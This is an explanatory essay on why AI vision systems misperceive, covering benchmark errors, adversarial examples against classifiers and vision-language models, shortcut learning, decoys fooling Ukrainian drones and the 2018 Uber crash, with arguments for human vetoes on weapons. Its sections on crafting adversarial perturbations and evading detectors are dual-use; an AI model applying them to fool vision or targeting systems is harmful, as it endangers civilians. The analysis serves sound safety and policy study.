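GPT-5.6 Sol was among OpenAI's leading models in July 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra was available by November. Candidate questions did not have to defeat either model to get into the exam, so comparing the two is reasonably fair, although answers from some of the tested models influenced which questions the researchers later removed. Scores on another test rose even faster. In January, The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reported that AI systems scored zero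 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover. OpenAI has since reported a score of 99.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra. A claim that a particular visual failure is a lasting limit of machines will probably be out of date within months, although researchers have so far kept finding new failures.

### Whether the models misunderstand or misperceive

Kelly and colleagues had a model, Claude Fable 5.2, sort a sample of the wrong answers by cause. It classified 73 percent as errors of visual perception, and a second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, classified 72 percent that way. The researchers only spot-checked the labels, so these figures are approximate. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture (31 percent of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23 percent).

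Most of the counting errors were near misses, such as being off by one. Counting five mugs without steam when there are four is a mistake people also make, and it is very different from labelling a cat as a football. The model has evidently understood the question and has some idea of what mugs and steam are.

The effect of extra reasoning also suggests that much of the trouble lies in the visual input. Current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and users can often choose how much effort goes into this. When the researchers lowered the effort from high to low, Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 percent on vision tasks. Across all 18 models, high effort added almost 30 points on logical deduction and less than 2 on counting objects.

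A likely explanation is that reasoning can use only what the model has taken in from the picture. The text of a sum contains every digit, and each written step is a chance to catch a mistake. A picture must first be converted into numerical features, and if two overlapping keys on a ring merge at that stage, further writing will not separate them. Chen and colleagues call this the "verbalization bottleneck". A red car on a road is easy to put into words, but the exact curve of a line is not, so a model that reasons in words loses it. They inferred this mainly from the models' mistakes. They also trained a small model on 1,400 similar puzzles with a method that tends to lengthen reasoning. Its overall score rose from 13.1 to 17.9 percent, but its score on following lines and paths fell from 10.8 to 9.6 percent.

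If the model fails because it misreads the picture, better access to the picture should help. Kimi also published results on ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17 percent of them at least once in five tries, and 35 percent when it could run Python. But code helps with calculation as well as with inspecting an image, so the improvement doesn't show that misreading was the cause. A cleaner experiment would give the model an exact written description of the picture, much as the *New Yorker* study did with cartoons. If the model then answered correctly, the original error came from misreading the picture.

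Some failures do look like gaps in understanding. To count the blocks in a drawing of a stack, a viewer has to infer which blocks are hidden, which takes an internal model of the stack. In January the best model counted correctly 20.5 percent of the time, and adults always did. In about 8 percent of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked. For example, it gave the textbook solution to a well-known riddle when the question had changed the riddle's key condition. This is close to what the ICRC means by a failure to grasp context, because the question contained the decisive fact and the model didn't use it. But people do this too. When one candidate question asked about an event that never happened, three of the four testers named a real treaty.

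### What a human check would catch

People and models tend to fail on different questions. On the 315 candidate questions, the testers were least accurate on mathematics and reasoning, at 76 to 77 percent, and most accurate on vision, at 84 percent. The models did best in mathematics and worst in vision. A person is therefore a useful check on a machine's reading of a picture, such as its count of the people beside a truck, which affects whether attacking the truck would be proportionate.

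That check will miss many errors if it happens only when the machine's answer contains some sign of doubt. Of the failed cases that Kelly and colleagues examined, only 7 percent of those from OpenAI's models included an expression of doubt or an alternative, compared with 14 percent for Google's models and 39 percent for Anthropic's. To avoid automation bias, the operator also needs enough time to study the picture before seeing the machine's answer. The testers took about a minute per picture, and they were not under fire.

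## A school bus classified as an ostrich

Most counting errors in Humanity's First Exam were near misses of a kind that people also make. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported a much stranger kind of error. They could make a good classifier mislabel every picture they tried by changing it so slightly that people could hardly see a difference.

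One of the classifiers was AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The researchers took pictures that AlexNet labelled correctly and added a faint pattern to each. AlexNet then labelled them all "ostrich", including one of a school bus. The average change was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital photograph. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately altered, often in ways people can't see, so that a model misclassifies it.

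When the researchers covered handwritten digits in random noise until people could barely make them out, the classifier still got 51 percent right. Alterations about one sixteenth as strong, computed for a particular classifier, fooled it every time, so the pictures had not simply become harder to read. Networks with different designs or different training pictures also got between 2 and 87 percent of the altered digits wrong, depending on which network the digits were altered to fool and which one was tested.

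### A turtle classified as a rifle

A small change of angle or lighting usually undid these alterations. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) looked for surface patterns that would mislead a classifier on average across many simulated viewpoints. They 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with such patterns and photographed each 100 times from different positions. The classifier, Inception V3, labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and recognised a turtle in 2. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59, something else wrong in 31 and "baseball" in 10. It recognised plain copies of both objects every time.

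The researchers had picked "rifle" and "espresso" at random, so the result doesn't depend on any likeness between turtles and guns. In simulation they tried 20 random labels on each of ten objects, including a car and a taxi. On average, the classifier gave the chosen label in 83.4 percent of views.

### Why many tiny changes add up

To find an adversarial example, a program adjusts an image's pixels until the classifier mislabels it, while keeping fixed the weights that training would adjust.

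Szegedy and colleagues stated this as a search for the smallest change that alters the label. Let x be the list of pixel values, r the list of changes and f the classifier. For a chosen wrong label l, the task is to

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l,

where ‖r‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Every value in x + r must also stay between 0 and 1, so that the result is still a picture. The exact answer is hard to compute, but an approximate one was enough to fool every network in the study.

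*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such a small r can be enough, using a simple classifier that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it has 10,000 inputs, half with a weight of 0.01 and half with a weight of −0.01. If every input shifts by 0.02, upwards if its weight is positive and downwards if it is negative, each shift adds only 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 to the score, but all 10,000 together add 2. In general, the score moves by the size of the shift, times the average size of the weights, times the number of inputs.

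A change of 2 in one raw number can decide the label. For example, raw numbers of 4 for truck, 2 for bus and 1 for tank give truck a score of 84 percent. If the number for bus rises by 2, truck and bus tie at about 49 percent each, and any further rise changes the label to bus.

Larger images need even smaller changes. With 150,528 inputs and weights of the same size, shifting each input by 0.0013, about a third of one brightness step, moves the score by 2.

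Random noise changes the score much less because its effects mostly cancel out. If a coin toss decides the direction of each of the 10,000 shifts, the average change is zero and a typical change is about 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02 in either direction. Shifts of the same size that all move the score the same way change it a hundred times as much.

Real networks are not linear, so this explanation is only rough. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* tested the explanation's main assumption in 2019 and found that networks behave less linearly in the direction of an adversarial change than in a random direction.

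A newer explanation is geometric. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated how many independent ways an image can vary while a network remains at least 90 percent confident that it shows, say, a cat. Real photographs of one kind of object vary in about 20 ways. For a standard network that takes small images of 3,072 numbers, the estimate was about 3,060. The region of images that the network classifies as "cat" therefore extends in nearly every available direction, so a small change to almost any picture can move it into that region. Most images in the region look like noise to people. Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions resisted attack better.

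### How current models fare

AlexNet and Inception V3 are obsolete, but newer classifiers share the weakness. The main defence is to train on altered images with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to reduce a network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. A public leaderboard, RobustBench, now ranks classifiers trained this way. *VanillaBench* (2026) explains that the leaderboard tests each classifier with a combination of four attacks.

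*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) examined four of these classifiers. The best two get 79 and 80 percent of ordinary ImageNet photographs right, and 60 and 62 percent when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 4 steps out of 255. This is a large improvement, since a standard network tested by Salvatore and colleagues fell from 95 percent to zero, though on a different collection of images and under larger changes. The figures under attack are upper limits, because someone may find a stronger attack.

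The classifiers that resisted small changes still did not classify images as people do. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures that each made two of the classifiers disagree, for instance about whether the picture showed a garbage truck or a military plane. Sixty people then chose between the same two labels. Each classifier matched the people's choices about half the time (48.6 to 51.3 percent), while the majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85 to 87 percent of the time.

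The average of 50 percent is weaker evidence against the classifiers than it seems, because when two classifiers give different answers to a question with two options, exactly one of them must match the person. The more informative result is that none of the four did clearly better than the others. A fairer comparison used 17 more classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3 percent of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time.

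Vision-language models have the same weakness. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) reports that changing each pixel by at most 4 brightness steps can make such a model describe something the picture doesn't show. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) tested four small models with publicly available weights. Each model described altered pictures in one sentence, and a judge checked whether the description had changed. *XSPA* (2026) cites earlier work showing that large models were also vulnerable, both when they chose labels and when they answered freely. Salvatore and colleagues found the same geometry in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The region of images that CLIP matched strongly with "a photo of a bedroom" varied in about as many ways as the region for a string of gibberish.

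It is less clear how well the leading models of late 2026 resist such alterations. Their developers keep the weights secret, which makes effective alterations harder to find, but those computed on one model sometimes work on another.

### Whether the models detect something real

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a classifier that calls a bus an ostrich is responding to something real in the image. On their account, photographs contain faint patterns that reliably correlate with particular categories but mean nothing to people. Training rewards a classifier for using anything that helps it predict the label, with no preference for features people would recognise, such as a dog's ears or tail.

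To support this, they took small photographs in ten categories, gave each a new label at random, and altered it slightly so that a standard classifier would assign it the new label. A picture that looked like a dog might now be labelled a ship. To a person, almost all the photographs looked mislabelled. The researchers then trained a new network on these photographs alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3 percent right, compared with 10 percent for guessing and 95.3 percent after normal training.

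In a stricter version, every picture in a category received the same wrong label, so everything a person could see pointed to the wrong answer. The network still got 43.7 percent right. It must have learned from the faint patterns, which must also occur in ordinary photographs.

This would explain why adversarial examples carry over from one network to another, since networks that learn from similar photographs pick up similar patterns. It would also mean that adding more ordinary training pictures will not solve the problem, because they contain the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues called adversarial examples a fundamentally human phenomenon, because people decide which similarities between pictures should count. They accepted that some adversarial examples may have other causes.

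Other researchers question how real or how alien these patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges the account by comparing different ways of training networks. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether the patterns belong to the objects or are artefacts, like the lens flare a camera produces. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the alterations that several networks produced for the same picture. The noise largely cancelled out, and in one case the shape of a frog emerged. People can therefore recognise at least some of what the networks respond to, once it is strong enough to see.

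### Whether the same images sway people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this directly in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They computed alterations that fooled ten networks at once and were strong enough to be visible. Thirty-eight people saw pictures for about 65 milliseconds each and had to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog.

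Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the altered pictures than on the originals. To test whether the alterations had just spoiled the pictures, the researchers also showed each picture with its alteration turned upside down. Twenty-two of the 35 did worse when the alteration was the right way up than when it was upside down. In another part of the experiment, people had to choose between two wrong labels. When a picture of an aeroplane, for example, was altered towards "dog", they chose "dog" over "cat" more often than expected by chance. With unlimited time, people generally recognised the objects in the altered pictures.

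*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2018) tested whether people could guess how a machine had labelled an image. In the first experiment, participants saw abstract patterns that AlexNet had labelled as familiar objects, and chose between AlexNet's label and a random one. They picked AlexNet's label 74 percent of the time. In a later experiment, participants chose from 48 labels, and 88 percent of them did better than chance. Among participants who judged 3D objects designed by Athalye and colleagues, 83 percent did better than chance.

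Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that such figures count the participants who beat chance, not the answers that matched the machine's. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a participant who agreed with the machine only twice counted as beating chance. By that measure, a blindfolded group would show 45 percent agreement. On average, participants matched the machine on 10 percent of the pictures, against 2 percent by chance, and on 59.6 percent of the 3D objects, against 50 percent by chance.

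They also ran an experiment with better alternatives. For a glowing orange curve that AlexNet had labelled "volcano", people could choose between volcano, lighter, missile and table lamp. On ten pictures with alternatives like these, people agreed with the machine 28.5 percent of the time, where chance is 25 percent. Apparently people had earlier been making educated guesses from colour and shape. Zhou and Firestone had themselves pointed out that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog, and a classifier cannot express that difference.

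The pictures in these experiments were abstract patterns or visibly altered. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, used much fainter alterations and gave people as long as they wanted. Participants saw two nearly identical versions of a picture and had to say, for instance, which was more like a cat, even if the picture showed something else. They favoured, by a few percentage points, the version that the networks also rated as more cat-like. This small effect appeared in every category the researchers tried. When people simply have to name an object, they answer according to what it is.

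Much larger effects are possible. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) used attack-resistant networks to design stronger alterations, though these were still small compared with the typical difference between two photographs. When shown images with the strongest alterations, people no longer named the original category in about 90 percent of their answers. Alterations designed with ordinary networks barely affected people.

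### Whether lack of understanding explains the error

Defina's phrase "mistakes that a human never would" fits adversarial examples well, since nobody with time to look would call the bus an ostrich. But this is partly because researchers keep the alteration small enough that people still see a bus. If it did change people's minds, one could say that the picture now showed something else. Camouflage and optical illusions exploit human vision in a comparable way, and a machine with a different sensor might not be affected by them.

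It also doesn't follow that understanding protects people. Zhou and Firestone suggested that people may be immune to the faintest alterations because their eyes cannot detect them, and ignoring a pattern they can't see requires no knowledge of buses. That explanation doesn't cover visible alterations, which people notice while still judging the image by the object it shows. Elsayed and colleagues thought that feedback within the visual system might explain people's resistance, since the networks they used had no feedback and very brief viewing gives it little time to work.

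Vision-language models have at least a partial internal model of the scenes they describe, but small alterations to an image can still mislead them. A better understanding of what buses are for does not help much if an earlier part of the model has already represented the bus as something else.

### The human as a fail-safe

Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, used these experiments to argue for human control of weapons. The law of war protects school buses in normal use, and "a human operator would never mistake a bus for an ostrich" because of such small changes. The three argue that even if autonomous weapons one day match or outperform conscientious soldiers statistically, as some people expect, a weapon could still make disastrous errors in situations its designers had not allowed for. A person involved in the decision could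 prevent some of these errors, so in their view armed forces should keep a human as a "fail-safe".

The danger is that a weapon mistakes a school bus for an armoured vehicle. Mistaking it for an ostrich, as in the title, would do no harm in itself. The turtle shows how the dangerous error could happen, because the researchers were free to choose which wrong label it received. An enemy would usually have more reason to make its own tanks look harmless, which would not endanger the bus. But Amoroso and colleagues also warn that an attacker could provoke friendly fire or unlawful strikes.

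They are right that a good average does not settle the matter. The network that fell from 95 percent to zero would have looked excellent in a trial without an opponent. An alteration that fooled one drone would also fool every other drone running the same software, whereas soldiers do not all make the same mistake at once. The argument also applies when nobody has computed the input, as when Marines hid from a sensor under a cardboard box.

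A human check can prevent nearly all wrongful attacks even when the person is less accurate than the weapon, provided the two make their errors independently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a weapon meets 10,000 civilian vehicles and wrongly classifies 100 of them as targets, while a person judging the same images would get 300 wrong. If the weapon may fire only when both classify a vehicle as a target, they will both be wrong about roughly 3 vehicles, so the check prevents about 97 of the 100 wrongful attacks.

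This works only if the person can veto an attack but not order one against the machine's advice. If either could start an attack alone, there would be 397 wrongful attacks. A veto will also stop some lawful attacks, and armed forces would have to accept that.

The benefit also depends on the operator actually judging the image. If the operator approves nine out of ten of the machine's proposals without looking, about 90 of the 100 errors go through. The 2026 strike on a school in Minab raises the separate question of whether reviewers look closely enough in practice.

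Adversarial examples are close to the ideal case for a human check, because the altered picture looks almost the same to people. An operator will see a bus if shown the camera image, but has no independent evidence if shown only the words "armoured vehicle, 97 percent". Amoroso and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can also target systems that only advise people, including the explanations those systems give. In one experiment they describe, a classifier correctly labelled a slightly altered picture of a truck, but its explanation pointed only to the cloudy sky behind it. Many weapons also use radar or other sensors whose raw data most people could not interpret at a glance.

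Sometimes there is no time for a check. The article does not object to the Phalanx and similar defences against incoming weapons, which have to react faster than a person can. For these, human control has to come mainly from limits people set in advance, such as where and when the weapon may operate. If those limits keep the weapon away from places where school buses drive, the buses' safety does not depend on someone noticing a misclassification.

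## Marines who hid from a sensor under a cardboard box

A group of US Marines once defeated a detector using a cardboard box, a fir tree and some gymnastics, without the computer and mathematics needed to find an adversarial example. The detector was meant to warn a squad that people were approaching. It was an early prototype from Squad X, a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which develops new technology for the Pentagon. According to DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019), the programme aimed to make artificial intelligence "a true partner" of infantry squads.

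Paul Scharre, an Army veteran and former Pentagon policy analyst, tells the story in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), citing Phil Root, the deputy director of DARPA's Defense Sciences Office. For six days, Marines walked around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh day they put it in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to get close enough to touch it without being detected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two more hid under a cardboard box, and Root recalled that "you could hear them giggling the whole time" (Task & Purpose, *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*). Another stripped a fir tree and walked behind it. Press accounts of the book do not mention what the other three did.

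### What is missing from the story

The story is second-hand, and the press accounts omit most of what an engineer would want to know, including the model's name, the date, the amount of training footage and the score at which the detector raised an alarm. They also do not report how reliably it detected people who simply walked up to it on the seventh day.

False alarms matter too. A detector that analyses ten frames a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If it wrongly reports a person in one frame out of 10,000, the squad gets three or four false alarms an hour and may stop paying attention. Engineers can reduce false alarms by raising the detection threshold, but the detector then misses more people. Without knowing the threshold and the false alarm rate, nobody can tell how much of the Marines' success came from what the detector had learned and how much from its settings.

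Eight people are also a small sample. A detector that caught such tricks three times in ten would miss eight in a row about 6 percent of the time. The pair under the box were one attempt, which makes the sample even smaller. DARPA told Business Insider that this was an early prototype, and that in the next experiment the team "demonstrated a detection ability that exceeded expectations" in a much harder environment (*Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box*, 2023). Scharre himself told Task & Purpose that the result was no guide to what AI could do in 2023.

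### Why a detector can miss a somersaulting man

Scharre attributes the failure to distribution shift, since the detector was trained on people walking and the marines were doing something else. Root noted that a tank looks like a tank even when it moves, whereas a person looks different when walking, standing or carrying a weapon. But a change in the data causes errors only if the detector relies on features that the change removes.

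Suppose engineers label 1,000 clips that show a walking Marine and 1,000 that do not. A detector trained on them could learn to identify a person as a tall, narrow shape with swinging legs, or as a human body in any posture. Both rules classify all 2,000 clips correctly, so the labels don't favor the second, and the detector may well learn the first if it is easier to learn. A few clips of somersaults would distinguish the two rules.

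A rule like the one about swinging legs is a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the problem with a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the arrangement changed, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing, because it had learned the positions rather than the shapes.

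The same thing happens with real photographs. Some networks recognised cows on grass but not on a beach, and one labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. A program for finding pneumonia in X-rays did well at the hospitals that had supplied its training data and worse at others. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and to factor in how common pneumonia was there.

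Ordinary testing does not expose such shortcuts because developers usually take the test images from the same collection as the training images. If the Squad X engineers had tested the detector on footage held back from their six days of recording, it might have done very well before the game.

Animals and people learn shortcuts as well. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze, despite their poor colour vision, because they could smell the paint. Students who memorise a textbook can do well in a multiple-choice exam without understanding the argument. But people rely on the background much less than the networks did. They usually recognise an object in an unexpected place, though more slowly.

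More varied footage would probably have dealt with the somersaults, since the whole body was in view. The box is a harder case because the picture may not show a person at all. A viewer has to know that boxes don't cross a traffic circle by themselves, which is knowledge about causes, so the box fits the ICRC's argument about understanding better than the somersaults do. Yet a simple motion sensor, which understands nothing, would have reported the box too. (It would also have reported every dog and plastic bag.)

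Scharre wrote that a human "would have easily seen through" these tricks. The accounts mention no human sentry for comparison, but he is surely right about the box, since the Marines under it were giggling. A sentry can also report that something odd is approaching without knowing what it is, which a detector trained only to find people cannot do. In *Macbeth*, a messenger sees soldiers advancing behind branches from Birnam Wood and doesn't understand what is happening, but he still reports that the wood is moving.

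### How far larger training sets have closed the gap

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested how well Inception V3, the classifier that mistook a turtle for a rifle, recognised objects in unusual poses. They used 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a fire truck. The classifier was right 83 percent of the time from ordinary angles, but when the researchers turned and moved the objects at random, it recognised the typical object in only 3 percent of poses. A turn of about 8 degrees could change a correct label to a wrong one. The random poses included buses that were upside down or far away, so the classifier would do much better than 3 percent on a real street.

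The researchers also added odd poses to AlexNet's training data. Its error rate on new poses of the same objects fell from 99.7 to 6.7 percent, but on seven objects it had not seen in training, it still got 89.2 percent of the poses wrong. It had learned what the training objects looked like from all sides, and little of this carried over to other vehicles.

Both networks had originally learned from 1.2 million photographs. Many later models learned from hundreds of millions or billions, and some are far better at recognizing objects in strange poses. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested people and models on pictures of rotated objects, with two names to choose from for each. People with unlimited time to look got 98.9 percent right. The best of five networks built only for vision got 70.1 percent, and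 Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model, got 97.7 percent. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the networks, because the researchers had picked nearly half of the rotated pictures because another network had misidentified them. On the rest, the best of the five got 82 percent. People did much worse when they saw each picture for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, so their advantage depends on having time to look.

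Models have made similar progress on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its model scored 88.4 percent on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 79 percent on ObjectNet, compared with 87.3 and 66.4 percent for its predecessor, DINOv2. The gap between the two scores shrank from about 21 points to 9. But *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) warns that leading vision models can still fail badly on objects seen from unusual angles. A drone's camera normally views objects from above, an angle that is unusual in photographs from the web.

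Models may score better only because they have now seen similar pictures in training. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that blur, noise and bad weather are now common in training data from the web. They created six distortions that rarely occur there, such as covering an object with stickers or rebuilding a picture out of smaller pictures, and tested 58 models and 19 people on them. The best models matched or beat the best people on most of the distortions, although people still did better on the strongest version of one. But one model that recognised 99.8 percent of the undistorted pictures recognised only 24.6 percent when stickers covered part of the object.

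The models' errors also differed from the people's. Models and people scored between 0 and 0.4 on a scale where 1 means two viewers fail on exactly the same pictures and 0 means their errors overlap only by chance. This supports the claim that machines make unfamiliar mistakes, but it also means people fail on some pictures that machines get right.

Vision-language models have almost the opposite weakness from the Squad X detector, because they can rely too much on what they know about the world. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five models on altered pictures of familiar things, such as a puma with five legs, using questions such as whether the animal had four legs. The models were always right about the original pictures but only 25 percent of the time about the altered ones. *CounterCount* (2026) found the same problem in 16 models, with pictures such as a rabbit with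 four ears. People counted correctly in 97.5 percent of the altered pictures, and the models in 49.5 percent on average. Most of the wrong answers gave the usual number. The models' internal numbers contained some of the evidence for the right answer, but the models did not fully use it.

A weapon that makes this kind of error could report that an unarmed man is holding a rifle because he is standing where gunmen usually stand. People make such mistakes too. Knowing the context helps a viewer interpret a blurred picture, but it can also override what the picture shows.

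### Drones in Ukraine that recognise their targets

In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio links between drones and their operators, so some drones carry software that can complete an attack without the link. The operator often flies the drone towards a target and marks it on the screen. The software then tracks that part of the picture and steers the drone into the target, even if the link fails. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* ("It is already impossible to stop development", 2026) reports that drones with AI are becoming more common and that jamming may lose its effectiveness against them.

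A drone of this type is not an autonomous weapon system as defined here, because a person has selected the individual target. The software only has to follow the object and may not need to classify it. Other drones automate more of the process. In Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it, now without an operator"), an article for Radio Svoboda, a user praises software that finds targets from a kilometre away and marks them with a square. "You may not even see this target," the user says. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that Russia's V2U drone could search for and select targets by itself. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, treats full autonomy as something the war is bringing closer, which suggests that it is not yet the norm. It is hard to establish how much any particular model does without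 an operator, because manufacturers have reasons to exaggerate this and armies have reasons not to disclose it.

An operator who can't make out the target can approve the square around it, but has no way to check what is inside. Waiting until the drone is closer would help, if the link lasts that long. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers a kilometre in 36 seconds, long enough for a civilian car to pull up beside the target. If jamming has cut the link by then, nobody can call off the attack.

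### Camouflage, decoys and weather

Russian forces have painted some trucks in bold stripes, which might hide them from Ukrainian drones that use AI. In *Zebra Trucks*, Chapple compares the patterns to the dazzle camouflage that navies used in the First World War to confuse human observers about a ship's course and speed. The Ukrainian version of the article, *Камуфляж «зебри»*, quotes the explanation that a pattern missing from a drone's database will make the drone less effective. The technical term for this problem is distribution shift.

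Experts told Chapple that any vivid pattern works only for a short time. Once Ukrainian engineers have enough pictures of striped trucks, they can add them to the training data. If only military trucks have stripes, a classifier may learn to rely on them. The paint would then make the trucks easier to find, at least until the Russians changed it again. Both sides keep adapting in a war, but the Marines had one day to look for weaknesses in a detector that stayed the same.

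Decoys instead offer the drone something that looks like a target. Brüggmann (2026), in *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg*, reports for the German newspaper taz that China is supplying Russia with more and more inflatable models of military equipment to attract Ukrainian drones. In November 2026, Miller (2026), in *Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones*, described mannequins in Russian trenches. The Ukrainian news agency UNN, in *росіяни почали розставляти манекени солдатів на ТОТ*, wrote that the Russians were building false firing positions with mannequins to distract drones that use machine vision.

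A viewer might check for engine heat, tracks in the mud or soldiers nearby to tell whether a tank is an inflatable decoy. A program could use these clues too, if it had the sensors and the training. Additional Protocol I expressly permits camouflage and decoys, so weapon designers have to expect them.

People also fall for decoys, and armies design many deceptions to fool people. According to Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)*, Russian forces place dummy weapons where Ukrainian drone operators will easily see them, near real equipment that is much better hidden. An operator who knows that armies hide their valuable equipment might be suspicious of a launcher in plain view, if given some time to think. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recalls that his first task in a command post at Pokrovsk,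 in January 2025, was to make a fake radio call because the Russians were listening, a trick that relied on them understanding what he said.

Fog, snow and darkness can cause a distribution shift without any enemy action. The large models in laboratory tests handle bad weather better than earlier models, partly because they were trained on pictures of it. A small detector trained on summer footage may do badly in winter. Some accuracy figures are public for Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for recognising objects in images, but comparable figures for the drones in Ukraine are hard to find.

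### Missed targets and wrongful attacks

In the story, the Squad X detector erred only by missing people who were there. Such an error can be fatal to a squad that relies on the detector for warning. If a weapon makes the same error, a soldier whom the attacker could lawfully have killed survives. The ICRC is mainly worried about attacks on people and objects that the law protects, and the Marines' success is not direct evidence that a machine would wrongly attack them.

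However, the two errors are connected through the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone encounters 100 military trucks and 100 civilian trucks, and attacks whenever the score for "military truck" is above 90 percent. It attacks 80 of the military trucks and 2 of the civilian ones. Then the enemy paints its trucks, and only 40 of them still score above 90 percent. The drone's owners could lower the threshold to 70 percent to get back to 80, but the drone might then attack 10 of the civilian trucks, which look the same as before. The owners' response to the paint would have made the drone more dangerous to civilians.

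Decoys give a drone's owners a reason to be more careful, for example by requiring body heat or movement before it attacks a human figure. This would save ammunition, but it would not protect a farmer, who also moves and gives off heat. To tell a farmer from a soldier, the weapon or its operator needs other information, such as what the person is carrying and doing.

An operator's veto can stop a wrongful attack, but it would not have helped detect the Marines, because the detector raised no alarm for anyone to review. Someone would have had to watch the video itself to catch them.

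## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, obtained the car's data and published a timeline in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). No armed force has released such a log for a comparable failure, and DARPA has not published what the Squad X detector recorded as the Marines approached.

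Three months earlier, the ICRC had cited the fatal 2018 crash in its report on autonomy and computer vision as a case in which a self-driving car "failed to identify a pedestrian crossing the road". According to the log, the car did detect the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away, but its software never correctly predicted her path.

### How the car predicted movement

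Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The software combined their data to track each object and label it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal assigned according to its label. For example, the software assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane.

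Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. The software assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it predicted that the object would stay where it was. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing, but could still project their path from their speed, though only while it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

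### The last six seconds

The woman was walking from the left-hand side of the road towards the right-hand lane, where the car was travelling at about 71 kilometres an hour. The NTSB lists these labels and predictions:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
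| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

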